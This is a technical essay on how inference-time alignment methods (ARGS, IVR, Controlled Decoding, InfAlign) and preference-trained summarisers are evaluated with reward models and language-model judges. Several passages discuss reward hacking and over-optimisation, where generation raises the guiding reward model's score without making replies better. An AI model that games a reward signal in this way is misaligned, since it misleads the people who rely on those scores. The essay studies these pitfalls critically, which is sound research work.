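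Accuracy is a harder problem because a single preference combines it with every other quality. A labeller may reasonably prefer a summary with four important points and one small error to a summary with two points and no errors, so the summary with the error is labelled as better. The separate ratings could help, but the released data include them only for the validation and test sets. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) used these sets, with 8,585 and 6,313 samples, to train and test separate reward models for accuracy, coverage and coherence. Most researchers train on the much larger set of comparisons, so their reward models produce a single score.

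Later work suggests that this score is a poor guide to accuracy. *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (2023) trained a summariser to write statements that follow from the source text, and compared it on TL;DR posts with a model trained on human preferences. The preference-trained model was about as consistent with the posts as an ordinary supervised model, and the model trained for consistency did better than both. It also did better on a second automatic measure that wasn't used in training, so exploiting its reward doesn't fully explain the gain.

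This seems at odds with the 2020 ratings, in which feedback-trained models beat imitation models on accuracy too. The two studies used different models, and one used human judgments while the other used automatic checks, so they don't settle whether training on preferences makes summaries more accurate. In both studies, though, the main benefit of this training was something other than accuracy.

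The conflict also appears when models are trained for factual accuracy. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) trained models to avoid factual errors, then asked ChatGPT to compare their summaries with others. ChatGPT preferred the summaries from RLHF models. The reasons it gave favoured more detail, and the consistency-trained models had left out minor details to avoid mistakes. A language model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, but the result fits the earlier pattern, in which coverage improved most and longer summaries had an advantage.

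Some researchers now instruct the judge to consider accuracy. *SAW* (2026) has a Google Gemini model mark TL;DR summaries out of ten and caps the mark at four if a summary contains a significant invented fact. The judge also uses the poster's summary as a guide to what matters, so a good summary can lose marks for omitting something the poster happened to mention.

### What a rise from 3.2 to 4.3 means

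*Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how researchers use the dataset now. Its method, Iterative Value Refinement (IVR), is a form of guided decoding. The base model writes four summaries of each training post, and a value function learns from their reward-model scores how to score unfinished text. In the next round, the value function guides the model as it writes new summaries, then trains further on those. This is meant to show the value function more of the good summaries it is supposed to find, because the base model's ordinary output contains too few of them.

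IVR generates the final summaries with block-by-block guidance, but it keeps several unfinished candidates at each step instead of one. This search has no penalty for moving away from the base model. Liu and colleagues tested it on 300 randomly chosen posts. They trained their own reward model on the TL;DR comparisons and used it both to label the value function's training data and to score the results.

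The table gives each method's mean reward and the preference that the Bradley-Terry formula would predict if the method gained the same amount on every post. ARGS, FUDGE and VAS are earlier guided-decoding methods.

| Method | Mean reward | Predicted preference over the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.2 | 50% |
| ARGS | 3.55 | 59% |
| FUDGE | 4.05 | 70% |
| VAS | 4.15 | 72% |
| IVR without the second round | 4.25 | 74% |
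| IVR | 4.3 | 75% |

Stiennon and colleagues shifted their reward model's scores to make the posters' summaries average zero, so readers at least know that a positive score is above that average. Liu and colleagues describe no such reference point, so readers can't tell from a mean of 4.3 whether IVR's summaries are better than the ones people wrote.

The gain of 1.1 points shows that IVR found summaries that the reward model rates clearly higher than the base model's. Concluding that people would prefer them 75% of the time requires further assumptions, including that the gains are evenly spread. If a quarter of the posts gained 4.4 points and the rest gained nothing, the mean would still rise by 1.1, but the predicted preference would be only 62%.

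Another assumption is that a one-point lead corresponds to a 73% preference. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), an attempt to reproduce the OpenAI study, checked this property, called calibration, on TL;DR reward models and found that it was still imperfect. Liu and colleagues don't report their reward model's calibration or how often it agrees with the labellers. Calibration on ordinary summaries also may not hold for summaries that a search has picked for their high scores.

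Length could also account for some of the gain. In the two summarisation examples that Liu and colleagues print, the base model's summaries have 19 words each, while IVR's have 41 and 43. The longer ones do seem better. In one example, a man asks whether to give up on a woman who doesn't want a relationship, and only IVR's summary includes his question. But two examples aren't enough to tell whether the reward model scores IVR's summaries higher because they cover more or because they are longer. Liu and colleagues don't report correcting the summary results for length or checking them with people or another judge. They did check their dialogue results with GPT-4, because they thought it might catch reward hacking.

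They also plotted reward against KL divergence for a version of the method that samples tokens instead of searching. The three earlier methods' rewards began to fall once the divergence per token passed 0.4, while IVR still scored about 3.5 at 0.8. This is good evidence that IVR's value function predicts the reward more reliably. But we can learn little from it about over-optimisation of the kind found in 2020, where the reward kept rising and only human judgments showed that the summaries had got worse.

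A second judge can show which differences are robust. *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) used both a reward model and GPT-4 to judge fine-tuned summarisers, and measured win rates against the model before reinforcement learning. PPO and ReMax are two reinforcement-learning algorithms, and XRLHF is the extra training step that the paper proposes.

| Training | Pythia 2.8B, reward model | Pythia 2.8B, GPT-4 | Llama 2 7B, reward model | Llama 2 7B, GPT-4 |
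|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 65.8% | 70.4% | 63.6% | 68.4% |
| ReMax | 62.7% | 71.2% | 69.6% | 67.9% |
| PPO with XRLHF | 76.8% | 79.2% | 75.2% | 72.5% |
| ReMax with XRLHF | 75.6% | 80.4% | 77.4% | 78.1% |

XRLHF helped in every case according to both judges, although the reward model was not an independent judge, because it had selected the poor responses that XRLHF was meant to correct. The two judges ranked PPO and ReMax differently in three of the four possible comparisons, including one where the reward model put ReMax six points ahead. IVR's lead of 0.15 points over VAS corresponds to a predicted preference of about 54%, so a different judge could easily reverse it.

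## ARGS: when the guiding reward model also does the scoring

ARGS (Alignment as Reward-Guided Search), one of the methods that IVR outperformed on the Reddit summaries, is a simple form of guided decoding that applies an ordinary reward model at every token. Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024) introduced it and tested it mainly on the Anthropic dialogue data. Researchers still use it as a baseline, and some also use its main measure of success, which is the mean reward assigned by the same reward model that guided the text.

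### How ARGS chooses a token

At each step, ARGS takes the base model's k most likely next tokens as candidates. It adds each one to the text so far, runs the reward model on the result, and computes:

score(token) = log P(token | text so far) + w · r(text so far + token)

The weight w sets how much the reward counts. ARGS-greedy takes the candidate with the highest score, while ARGS-stochastic draws one at random, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to be chosen. At w = 0, ARGS-greedy is the same as greedy decoding, which always takes the base model's most likely token.

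Suppose a user asks for advice on job interviews, and the base model is about to write the first word of its reply. The table uses invented numbers and k = 3.

| Candidate | Probability | Log-probability | Reward | Score at w = 1 | Score at w = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What | 50% | −0.69 | 1.0 | 0.31 | 0.81 |
| Try | 20% | −1.61 | 1.8 | 0.19 | 1.09 |
| Sorry | 10% | −2.30 | 0.6 | −1.70 | −1.40 |

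At w = 1, ARGS-greedy picks "What", and the reply probably opens with a question about the job. At w = 1.5 it picks "Try", and the reply starts to give advice. ARGS then repeats the process for the next word.

The choice changes at a weight w of about 1.15. If the reward model's scores were twice as large, it would change at half that weight, so the same w can guide strongly with one reward model and weakly with another. This makes settings hard to compare across papers. Khanov and colleagues used w = 1.5 and k = 10 on the Anthropic data, while *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) ran ARGS as a baseline on the same data with w = 1.0 and k = 25.

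### Results on the Anthropic data

Khanov and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a 2023 model from Meta, on the preferred replies in the Anthropic data. They then trained a reward model that matched 74.58% of the labels in a validation set. They chose the w and k that gave the highest mean reward on validation prompts, then generated replies of up to 128 tokens to the test prompts. They did not report separate results for the helpful and harmless parts of the data.

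The ARGS paper used three automatic measures. Mean reward came from the same reward model that guided the decoding. Diversity measures how little a reply repeats itself, by multiplying the shares of two-word, three-word and four-word sequences that are distinct. Coherence measures how similar the prompt and reply are in meaning, using a separate model that turns each text into a list of numbers. Diversity and coherence can detect repetitive or rambling text, but not harmful text. If a prompt asked how to commit a burglary, clear and varied instructions would score well on both.

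GPT-4 also scored pairs of replies from 1 to 10 on 300 random test prompts, based on helpfulness, harmlessness and other qualities. The table's last column gives the share of prompts on which ARGS-greedy won or tied against each method. The first four methods are ordinary ways of choosing tokens without a reward model.

| Method | Mean reward | Diversity | Coherence | ARGS-greedy wins or ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
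| Greedy decoding | 5.73 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 64.3% |
| Top-k sampling | 5.48 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 54.3% |
| Nucleus sampling | 5.12 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 55.3% |
| Contrastive search | 5.25 | 0.82 | 0.47 | 62.0% |
| ARGS-stochastic | 6.56 | 0.77 | 0.53 | not tested |
| ARGS-greedy | 6.87 | 0.67 | 0.53 | – |

Khanov and colleagues report a 19.56% gain in reward over greedy decoding. The percentage is misleading because the zero point of a reward scale is arbitrary. Adding 10 to every score would leave every comparison unchanged but cut the improvement to about 7%. The gain of 1.14 points is more informative. If it were the same on every prompt, the Bradley-Terry formula would predict a 76% preference for ARGS.

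GPT-4's judgments are less favourable to ARGS. The 54.3% win-or-tie rate against top-k sampling is weak evidence that ARGS is better, because the rate counts ties as wins, so two equally good methods would score above 50%. With 300 prompts, the margin of error is also nearly six points either way. If GPT-4 gave equal scores to more than about 9% of those pairs, ARGS lost more often than it won.

The reward model and GPT-4 also rank the two baselines differently. ARGS has a larger reward lead over top-k sampling than over greedy decoding, but in GPT-4's comparisons it did much worse against top-k sampling. The reward gap over top-k corresponds to a predicted preference of 80% for ARGS, compared with 54.3% from GPT-4.

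The printed examples suggest why greedy decoding was easy to beat. In five of the six, its response is a question to the user or a claim not to understand, while ARGS at least attempts an answer. But ARGS's answers can be repetitive. One about winter gloves calls them durable three times, and one about teaching addition has five sentences in a row that start with "I think the best way to".

### What a guide's own score can show

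Best-of-N makes it easy to calculate how misleading a guide's own score can be. With N = 4, the selected response beats the base model's in 80% of comparisons when the same scores select and judge the responses, even if those scores are random. An independent judge would prefer the randomly scored selection only 50% of the time, because selecting by random scores is the same as taking one response at random.

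A real reward model is better than random numbers but still makes errors. Suppose the guide's scores and true quality are both normally distributed, measured in standard deviations from the base model's average, and have a correlation of 0.5. The guide would then rank two random responses correctly two-thirds of the time. The highest of four scores averages 1.03 standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of 0.5, the response with that score has on average half as much true quality, so the true gain is only 0.51.

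| Correlation between guide and true quality | Gain by the guide's scores | True gain | Win rate by the guide's scores | True win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.03 | 0 | 80% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1.03 | 0.51 | 80% | about 65% |
| 1 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 80% | 80% |

The guide's scores are the same in every row, so they don't measure how good the guide is. In this model, a larger N always increases the true gain. Real reward models can make worse errors on the responses they score highest, and heavy selection may then reduce true quality.

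ARGS uses the guiding reward model to score unfinished text, which doesn't guarantee that the finished reply will score well. Its 1.14-point gain in that model's score is therefore evidence that the search works. This matters because even an excellent reward model doesn't help if the search can't find text that scores well.

The guiding reward model's score can also be used to compare two methods that optimise the same reward. Khanov and colleagues compared ARGS with PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, on another preference dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, using the same language model and reward model for both. ARGS scored 5.98 and PPO 5.88, so ARGS raised the reward about as well without changing any weights. Direct Preference Optimization scored 5.65, but it didn't use that reward model, so its lower score doesn't mean its answers were worse.

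### Scoring unfinished replies

Reward models are usually trained on complete responses, but ARGS uses them at each step to score partial ones. The score of a partial response may be a poor estimate of how good the finished one will be. This may be why mean reward in Khanov and colleagues' experiments rose with the reward weight w up to a point and then fell, even though the same reward model guided decoding and scored the results. They suspected that a high weight favours short-term rewards.

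The direct solution of finishing the reply for every candidate token and scoring the result would require 1,280 completions for one answer, given ten candidates at each of 128 steps.

In *From Outcomes to Processes*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured how well reward models score partial replies. They took pairs of replies from the Anthropic data, cut both replies to the same length, and checked whether the opening of the preferred one still scored higher. It did in 57% of pairs after 5 tokens and 60% after 50, where chance would give 50%.

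The reward models may still have judged the openings sensibly. Xie and colleagues also had GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, another general-purpose language model, compare the openings, and the reward models agreed with these judges more than 65% of the time at every length. But the judges' choices matched the final labels in fewer than 45% of pairs at 5 tokens and fewer than 65% at 50. Ties counted as mismatches, which may explain a figure below 50%. A good opening can lead to the worse reply, so even a sensible judgment of the openings may be a poor predictor of which full reply is better.

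The SP-PRM method retrains the reward model on partial replies. It cuts each pair of replies at several random points and trains the model to give the preferred reply's opening the higher score. A second reward model also scores the pairs. SP-PRM drops a pair if these scores contradict the label, and gives more weight to the remaining pairs with larger score gaps. Without this check, a recipe for scrambled eggs ended with "Serve serve serve," and ARGS's win-or-tie rate against a 3-billion-parameter base model fell to 46%.

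Xie and colleagues report that SP-PRM improved GPT-4 evaluation scores by 3.6% to 10.3%, though individual results varied more widely. The table shows results for the 3-billion-parameter model on the Anthropic data. Chunk-level beam search keeps several unfinished replies and extends them 30 tokens at a time.

| Method | Mean reward, original guide | Mean reward, SP-PRM | GPT-4 win-or-tie rate, original guide | GPT-4 win-or-tie rate, SP-PRM |
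|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS-greedy | 2.51 | 2.60 | 56.3% | 57.0% |
| Chunk-level beam search | 3.09 | 3.19 | 68.0% | 74.3% |
| Best-of-16 | 3.03 | 2.89 | 69.0% | 67.0% |
| Best-of-64 | 3.26 | 3.04 | 71.7% | 77.7% |

ARGS gained less than one point, although it relies on scores of fragments at every token. Best-of-64 gained six points without scoring any fragments, so better fragment scoring can't explain its gain. The extra training or the influence of the second reward model probably helped in some other way.

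The choice of judge also reverses the result for best-of-64, where SP-PRM lowered mean reward but raised the GPT-4 rate. Xie and colleagues took mean reward from the response-level reward models used in decoding, which probably means the original guide. If so, the fall is unsurprising, because best-of-64 with the original guide already selects the replies that guide scores highest.

The clearest sign of a problem with scoring fragments comes from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with definite answers. ARGS reduced accuracy from 54.0% to 45.5% for a model with 1 billion parameters and from 61.5% to 55.0% for one with 3 billion. It also lowered both models' mean score from the guiding reward model, which the search is meant to raise. SP-PRM brought accuracy back to 52.5% and 61.0%, still slightly below the results without guidance.

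### The same measures in 2026

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, reuse ARGS's three automatic measures and again compute mean reward with the guiding reward model. They argue that the original rewards may be too weak to overcome a strong bias in the base model. In their example, the base model has a 90% chance of giving a politically slanted answer, which has a reward of 1, and a 10% chance of giving a neutral answer, which has a reward of 2. Tilting the distribution with λ = 1 raises the neutral answer's chance to only 23%, whereas changing the rewards to 0 and 3 would raise it to 69%.

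Their method, Stackelberg reward shaping, is named after a type of game in which one player commits to a move and the other responds. Here, the provider of the reward model chooses the rewards, and the language model responds by optimising them. The method estimates a threshold for each prompt, then pushes rewards above it towards a fixed maximum and rewards below it towards zero.

The table gives mean rewards on the Anthropic data before and after shaping. The scores in the two columns come from different reward models, so they can't be compared.

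| Method | Qwen3-8B | Llama3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.76 | −0.24 |
| ARGS | 3.23 | 1.87 |
| ARGS with shaping | 3.33 | 2.04 |
| Controlled decoding | 3.09 | omitted |
| Controlled decoding with shaping | 3.23 | omitted |

Controlled decoding, Mudgal and colleagues' method, uses a separately trained scorer. Wang and colleagues left its Llama results out of their main comparison because it didn't improve on the base model. Under the Skywork-Llama reward model, mean reward dropped noticeably even with weak guidance. Under another reward model, UltraRM, the best setting gained only 0.06 points, which they considered indistinguishable from noise. Doubling the training data didn't help.

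This was one team's implementation with one base model, so it doesn't overturn the original results. Wang and colleagues suggest that the trained scorer failed to generalise to new prompts. The guiding reward model's own score was enough to reveal the problem, because a search that can't raise that score has failed regardless of how well the reward model judges quality.

When the reward model that guides the search also scores the results, its score can't show whether the search raised the reward without improving the replies. Wang and colleagues increased the reward weight in ARGS from 0.5 to 2 with Qwen3-8B. Mean reward rose, but GPT-4's win-or-tie rate for ARGS against the base model fell below 40%, so GPT-4 preferred the base model's reply on more than 60% of the prompts. Capping the reward at 2 for each token prevented this. GPT-4 has its own biases, but a reversal this large is hard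 to dismiss.

GPT-4's judgments also favoured the shaping method, which won or tied against the unshaped versions 66.8% of the time on average. But the size of the reward gap predicted those judgments poorly. With Llama, shaped ARGS's reward was 0.17 points higher than that of ordinary ARGS and 1.67 points higher than that of a version with a different reward adjustment, yet its win-or-tie rate was 59.3% against both.

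Wang and colleagues then scored some of the outputs with a reward model that had not guided them, and measured how often the reward models disagreed. They had Qwen3 write ten responses to each of 300 prompts. UltraRM and Skywork-Qwen, which guided Qwen3-8B, ranked 40.3% of the response pairs differently and gave the same response the highest score for only 19.7% of the prompts, compared with 10% by chance. UltraRM and Skywork-Llama ranked 31.0% of the pairs differently and gave the same response the highest score for 35.7% of the prompts. If the scores were normally distributed, as in the best-of-4 example, these pairwise disagreement rates would correspond to correlations of about 0.30 and 0.56.

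When UltraRM scored the replies that Skywork-Qwen had guided, shaped ARGS still beat ordinary ARGS by 0.06 points on UltraRM's scale. Wang and colleagues didn't include the base model in this check, so it is unclear how much of ARGS's original 0.47-point gain over the base model would remain if UltraRM did the scoring.

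## Controlled Decoding: a separate language-model judge and a limit on drift

Controlled Decoding, which Mudgal and colleagues developed at Google in 2023, avoids two weaknesses of the ARGS experiments. ARGS scores unfinished text with a reward model meant for complete replies, while Controlled Decoding trains a separate scorer for unfinished text. In its dialogue and summary tests, a much larger language model, rather than the reward model that guides decoding, compares the outputs with the base model's. The researchers plot each win rate against KL divergence from the base model.

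### Training a scorer for unfinished text

Mudgal and colleagues call the separate scorer a prefix scorer because it scores the beginning of a reply. It estimates V, the average reward the reply would get if the base model wrote the rest.

At each step, the method chooses the next-token probabilities that maximise

λ · advantage − KL divergence

The advantage is the average V after drawing a token from the new probabilities, minus the average V after drawing one from the base model's. The KL divergence covers only that token, and λ sets how much drift a gain in value is worth. Take the earlier example, where the base model gives 60% to a token that opens an insult (V = 0) and 40% to a civil one (V = 1). With λ = 1:

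| Chance of the civil token | Advantage | KL divergence (nats) | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (base model) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 64% | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.55 | −0.05 |
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.92 | −0.32 |

The best choice is 64%, the figure the exp(λV) rule gave earlier. Mudgal and colleagues prove that this rule always gives the unique maximum.

Controlled Decoding trains the scorer in two ways. The first, CD-FUDGE, builds on the FUDGE method. The base model writes a complete reply, the reward model scores it, and training pushes the scorer's estimate at every point in the reply towards that final score. One reply's score may be far from the average for replies with the same opening, but these errors cancel out over many replies.

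CD-Q, the paper's own method, trains the scorer on targets calculated from its current estimates. Suppose the reply so far is "You", and the base model gives 60% to "are" and 40% to "could". If the scorer currently rates these continuations at 0.2 and 0.7, the target for "You" is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.4. The reward model supplies the target only at the end of a reply, and repeated updates carry that information back to the beginning. CD-Q can learn from replies that another model wrote, but it needs the base model's probabilities during training.

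The finished scorer can reweight individual tokens or pick the best of K blocks, each M tokens long. Blockwise selection generates about as much text as best-of-K with the same K, but chooses again after every block. Beirami and colleagues compare the effect to scoring exponentially many complete replies.

### Response length as an exact reward

Mudgal and colleagues began with a reward that needs no reward model, the logarithm of a response's length divided by 1,024 tokens, because they wanted a test free of noise and over-optimisation. Using the same measure to guide decoding and judge the results is harmless here because the goal is to increase length.

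The base model was PaLM 2-XXS, the smallest model they used from Google's PaLM 2 family, and the prompts came from a collection of Reddit conversations. They compared Controlled Decoding with best-of-K and three fine-tuning methods: PPO, DPO (Direct Preference Optimization) and IPO, a variant of DPO with added protection against degenerate results. To make the comparison fairer, they trained DPO and IPO on pairs of the model's own replies, ranked by the experiment's reward.

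Blockwise CD-Q matched best-of-K, and both increased length more than the fine-tuned models at the same KL divergence. Blockwise CD-Q needed far fewer samples, reaching about the same length and divergence with K = 6 as best-of-K did with K = 50. Token-by-token control also beat the fine-tuned models. Blockwise CD-FUDGE did much worse than blockwise CD-Q, probably because its length predictions were noisier.

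Blockwise selection generates K candidates while a fine-tuned model generates one response, so Mudgal and colleagues also compared them at equal computation. They applied best-of-K to the DPO model and set K to 4, 8 and 16 for both methods. Blockwise CD-Q still did better, and its lead grew with K.

These results are good evidence that the search works when the scorer is accurate. But length is unusually easy to predict from a partial response, because any block that doesn't end the response leaves room for more text. A scorer can therefore do well largely by rejecting blocks that end the response early, but no rule that simple would identify a helpful reply.

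### Dialogue and summaries

For dialogue, Mudgal and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2-XXS into a reward model on the helpful and harmless parts of the Anthropic data together. They then trained the prefix scorers to predict its scores. As a check, they measured how often each model preferred the same complete reply as Anthropic's workers, on 1,500 pairs:

| Model | Training pairs | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|
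| Reward model | 80.4% | 70.9% |
| CD-FUDGE scorer | 63.2% | 62.9% |
| CD-Q scorer | 62.4% | 63.1% |

The scorers' test accuracy was nearly eight points lower than the reward model's. Mudgal and colleagues suspect that noisy training data is the cause, and they treat good accuracy on this test as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable scorer. The test is also easier than the scorers' real task, because blockwise selection requires them to compare fragments.

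The judge was PaLM 2-L, a much larger model, which was given a conversation with two replies and had to choose one. Token-by-token control gave little improvement over the other methods. Blockwise CD-Q and CD-FUDGE improved the replies substantially, but neither matched best-of-K. Blockwise CD-Q also clearly beat PPO and IPO. PaLM 2-L judged the Reddit summaries too, and there blockwise CD-Q beat IPO but again fell short of best-of-K.

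The most likely reason for the shortfall is that the scorer is less accurate than the reward model it approximates. Best-of-K ranks complete replies with the reward model itself, while blockwise selection ranks fragments with the scorer. When the reward was length, the CD-Q scorer predicted it well and the shortfall disappeared. This explanation fits less well with another result. When Mudgal and colleagues reused the dialogue scorer with a larger base model, PaLM 2-XS, without retraining it, CD-Q performed on par with best-of-K. They take this as evidence that the scorer generalises, but don't explain why it did relatively better with a model it hadn't been trained for.

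Later tests have done more to support the weak results for token-by-token control than to check the strong results for blockwise selection. Wang and colleagues found that Controlled Decoding didn't improve on Llama3-8B-Instruct, but they used only the token-by-token version. On Stanford Human Preferences, it raised Qwen3-8B's mean reward from 2.95 to 3.10, while ARGS reached 3.26 without training a scorer. These results are consistent with the original dialogue test, but they don't measure blockwise selection.

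In theory, Controlled Decoding can also choose a worse option, because V assumes that the base model will write the rest of the reply, when in fact the scorer will keep steering it. Suppose the base model opens 10% of its replies with "Maybe", and these always earn a reward of 0.6. The other 90% open with "Yes", and half of these earn 1 and half earn 0, so "Yes" has a value of 0.5. With a very large λ, Controlled Decoding always opens with "Maybe" and earns 0.6, although it could earn 1 by opening with "Yes" and then steering towards the better ending. Opening with "Maybe" also causes more drift (2.3 nats instead of 0.8) because the base model rarely does it.

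*Q♯* (2025) proves that this kind of failure can occur and proposes a different value function that avoids it. Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge that their token-level objective is more restrictive than one for whole replies. The proof does not establish how often real dialogue resembles the example, although the experiments in *Q♯* also favour its method.

### What the win rates measure

PaLM 2-L was a better judge here than the guiding reward model would have been, because no method had directly optimised for its choices. Several other features of the test also affect what the win rates mean.

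The dialogue prompts came from the Reddit conversations, with an added prompt about being helpful and harmless. The fine-tuned models also trained on Reddit conversations, so this choice doesn't obviously favour Controlled Decoding over them. It may penalise every method that follows the reward model, because the reward model was trained on a different kind of conversation, between Anthropic's workers and an assistant. The results are also weak evidence about harmlessness, since most Reddit conversations aren't attempts to extract dangerous help and a method could win often without having to refuse anything.

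Training one reward model on both parts of the Anthropic data has a similar effect. It gives no method an advantage, because they all optimise the same score, but it hides whether a gain came from helpfulness or harmlessness. The judge's instructions don't separate the two either. The criteria are which reply is more "helpful, polite, honest, sophisticated, emotionally aware, and humble-but-knowledgeable", and which one most people would choose. The instructions don't mention harm, so a reply that politely and knowledgeably explained how to shoplift would meet most of the criteria.

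The plot label "HH win rate" is therefore too broad. The results support a claim about which replies PaLM 2-L rates as more helpful and agreeable. In their impact statement, Mudgal and colleagues report that alignment techniques behaved inconsistently on safety and other socially consequential issues, and they urge extreme caution in applying them there.

The judge's instructions for summaries list the same six qualities. They omit accuracy and coverage of the main points, two of the qualities that Stiennon and colleagues' labellers rated. PaLM 2-L may have considered these anyway, since it was given the post and told that the task was to summarise it. If it followed the instructions more literally, the test favoured summaries that sounded sophisticated or kind. It is hard to say which method would benefit, but the result is weaker evidence of summary quality than the test's name suggests.

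The base model, reward model, prefix scorer and judge all came from the PaLM 2 family. If the reward model and PaLM 2-L both score certain phrases highly, selecting responses with those phrases will raise the win rate even if people wouldn't notice an improvement. This probably favours all the guided and fine-tuned methods over the base model. It matters less for comparisons between those methods. Even there, a method that follows the reward model more closely would gain more from a shared error, and best-of-K follows it most closely. Mudgal and colleagues don't report checking the judge's choices against people's.

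Controlled Decoding also benefits from longer replies if the judge prefers them. Blockwise CD-FUDGE made replies longer when it selected only for the dialogue reward. Mudgal and colleagues then combined the dialogue scorer with one that penalised length, which kept replies at about their original length but lowered the win rate, so some of the original gain depended on longer replies. That part of the gain may still be real, because a longer answer may contain something useful that a shorter one leaves out. The team ran this experiment to show that users can change the balance between goals without retraining, but it is also one of the more informative checks on the dialogue results.

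### Upper bounds beside measured drift

Researchers can estimate KL divergence directly for a fine-tuned model or token-by-token control, because both assign a probability to every reply. For best-of-K, the probability of returning a particular reply depends on how it ranks against everything else the base model might write, which nobody can compute. Mudgal and colleagues therefore used the upper bound log K − (K − 1)/K. For blockwise selection, they multiplied this bound by the number of blocks in the response, rounded up to a whole number, and averaged the result over prompts.

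With K = 4 and a response of 64 tokens, the bound grows as the blocks get shorter:

| Tokens per block | Number of choices | Upper bound on KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 64 (best-of-4) | 1 | 0.64 |
| 32 | 2 | 1.27 |
| 16 | 4 | 2.55 |
| 8 | 8 | 5.09 |

Plotting these bounds beside measured values makes both blockwise selection and best-of-K look worse than they are. Beirami and colleagues name Mudgal and colleagues' plots among those that understate best-of-K in this way. Exact values could therefore only increase the advantage of both methods over PPO and IPO.

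Comparing blockwise selection with best-of-K is harder, because both have bounds and repeated samples may loosen one more than the other. Four short blocks after "Thank you for" may well include duplicates, while four complete replies rarely will. Rounding up also counts a final block of three tokens as a full choice. The plots therefore probably penalise blockwise selection more than best-of-K, which might explain part of its shortfall on dialogue and summaries. This is unlikely to explain the whole shortfall, because the same kind of bound applied in the length experiment, where the two methods tied.

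The bound also affects the test of block size. Mudgal and colleagues found that shorter blocks gave a lower dialogue win rate for the same divergence. Part of this drop is probably real, because a scorer has less information in a short block and more chances to make a mistake. But halving the block length also doubles the bound, whether or not the true divergence doubles. Mudgal and colleagues didn't test blocks longer than 32 tokens, because the savings over best-of-K would disappear.

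Mudgal and colleagues point out another disadvantage for their method. Token-by-token control is designed to balance value against drift at each token, but they measured drift over the whole response. PPO, DPO and IPO optimise that whole-response balance directly, so the plots favour them.

The estimated divergence could be too high or too low for a combination of DPO and blockwise CD-Q, which had the best overall curve on dialogue. Mudgal and colleagues added the DPO model's own divergence, about 2.5 nats, to the bound for the block choices. That bound may be too high. But the scorer probably selects replies that DPO had already made more likely, and DPO's drift on those replies is greater than its average, so the total could also be too low. Because the combination did only slightly better at larger divergences, this estimate can't establish that it has the better tradeoff. The saving in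 samples is clearer. At a divergence of about 5 nats, the combination did as well with K = 8 as blockwise CD-Q alone did with K = 32, although ordinary best-of-K applied to the DPO model did equally well with K = 4.

Mudgal and colleagues considered only divergences below 10 nats, citing experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues as evidence that models show significant signs of overfitting beyond that point. The limit is sensible, but it restricts some methods much more than others. Best-of-K would need about 60,000 samples for its divergence bound to reach 10 nats, and blockwise selection with two blocks would need about 400 candidates per block. The limit therefore mainly excludes heavily fine-tuned models and strong token-by-token control. If their win rates kept rising past 10 nats, the plots would not show it, though those gains might well come from the overfitting that the limit is meant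 to exclude.

Staying below the limit doesn't rule out over-optimisation either. In Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation experiment, selecting by ROUGE stopped improving quality even though the divergence could not exceed 6.6 nats. The separate judge offers some protection, because a method that exploits errors peculiar to the reward model should eventually stop winning comparisons judged by PaLM 2-L.

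Later comparisons don't always control for drift. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) tested blockwise selection on 1,024 prompts from the Anthropic data and reported the worst-case reward among several. Choosing among four candidates for each 16-token block beat best-of-16 on complete 256-token responses. This supports the claim that blockwise selection reaches a high reward with fewer samples. But a 256-token response has 16 blocks, so the bound on divergence is 10.2 nats for blockwise selection, compared with 1.8 for best-of-16. At equal drift, best-of-K could still be better, as it was in Mudgal and colleagues' dialogue test.

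## InfAlign: a larger reward model treated as the true reward

Controlled Decoding leaves the base model's weights unchanged and changes how it generates text. InfAlign, which Balashankar and colleagues developed at Google, instead fine-tunes the model to do well when best-of-N or a similar procedure is applied later. It therefore isn't purely an inference-time method, though its success depends on what happens at inference time. Its experiments also use a different kind of judge, a reward model larger than the guiding one. This larger model decides every win, and the paper calls its scores "true rewards".

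### Why the selection procedure matters for training

Ordinary fine-tuning optimises a model for the case where the user sees a single response. The best model for that case can be a poor choice for best-of-N. Suppose model A always writes replies that score 6 out of 10, while model B scores 9 on 40% of attempts and 3 on the other 60%.

| Reply compared | Chance that B beats A |
|---|---|
| A single reply | 40% |
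| Best of four | 87% |
| Worst of four | 3% |

A is better for a user who gets one reply, but B is much better for a user whose system picks the best of four. A is also better against an attacker who keeps trying until the model misbehaves, because in four attempts B almost always produces at least one 3.

Balashankar and colleagues therefore measure an inference-time win rate, which compares the fine-tuned model with the base model after applying the same procedure to both. In a best-of-4 test, both models get four attempts, so 50% means no improvement, and the 80% ceiling for best-of-4 against a single response doesn't apply.

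InfAlign proves that the best model for any inference-time procedure is the solution to an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem with a suitably altered reward. Its method alters the reward in two steps, calibration and transformation, and then trains the model as usual.

### Calibration replaces scores with ranks

For each training prompt, the base model writes 100 responses and the guiding reward model scores them. The calibrated reward of any new response to that prompt is the share of those 100 that it matches or beats. A response that scores at least as high as 85 of them gets 0.85, whatever its raw score was.

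Raw scores are a problem because training maximises their average over prompts. In this invented example, a model improves from the base model's median response to one that beats 90% of the base model's responses.

| Prompt | Middle score | Score at 90% | Raw gain | Calibrated gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 3.0 | 3.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Letter of condolence | −1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0.4 |

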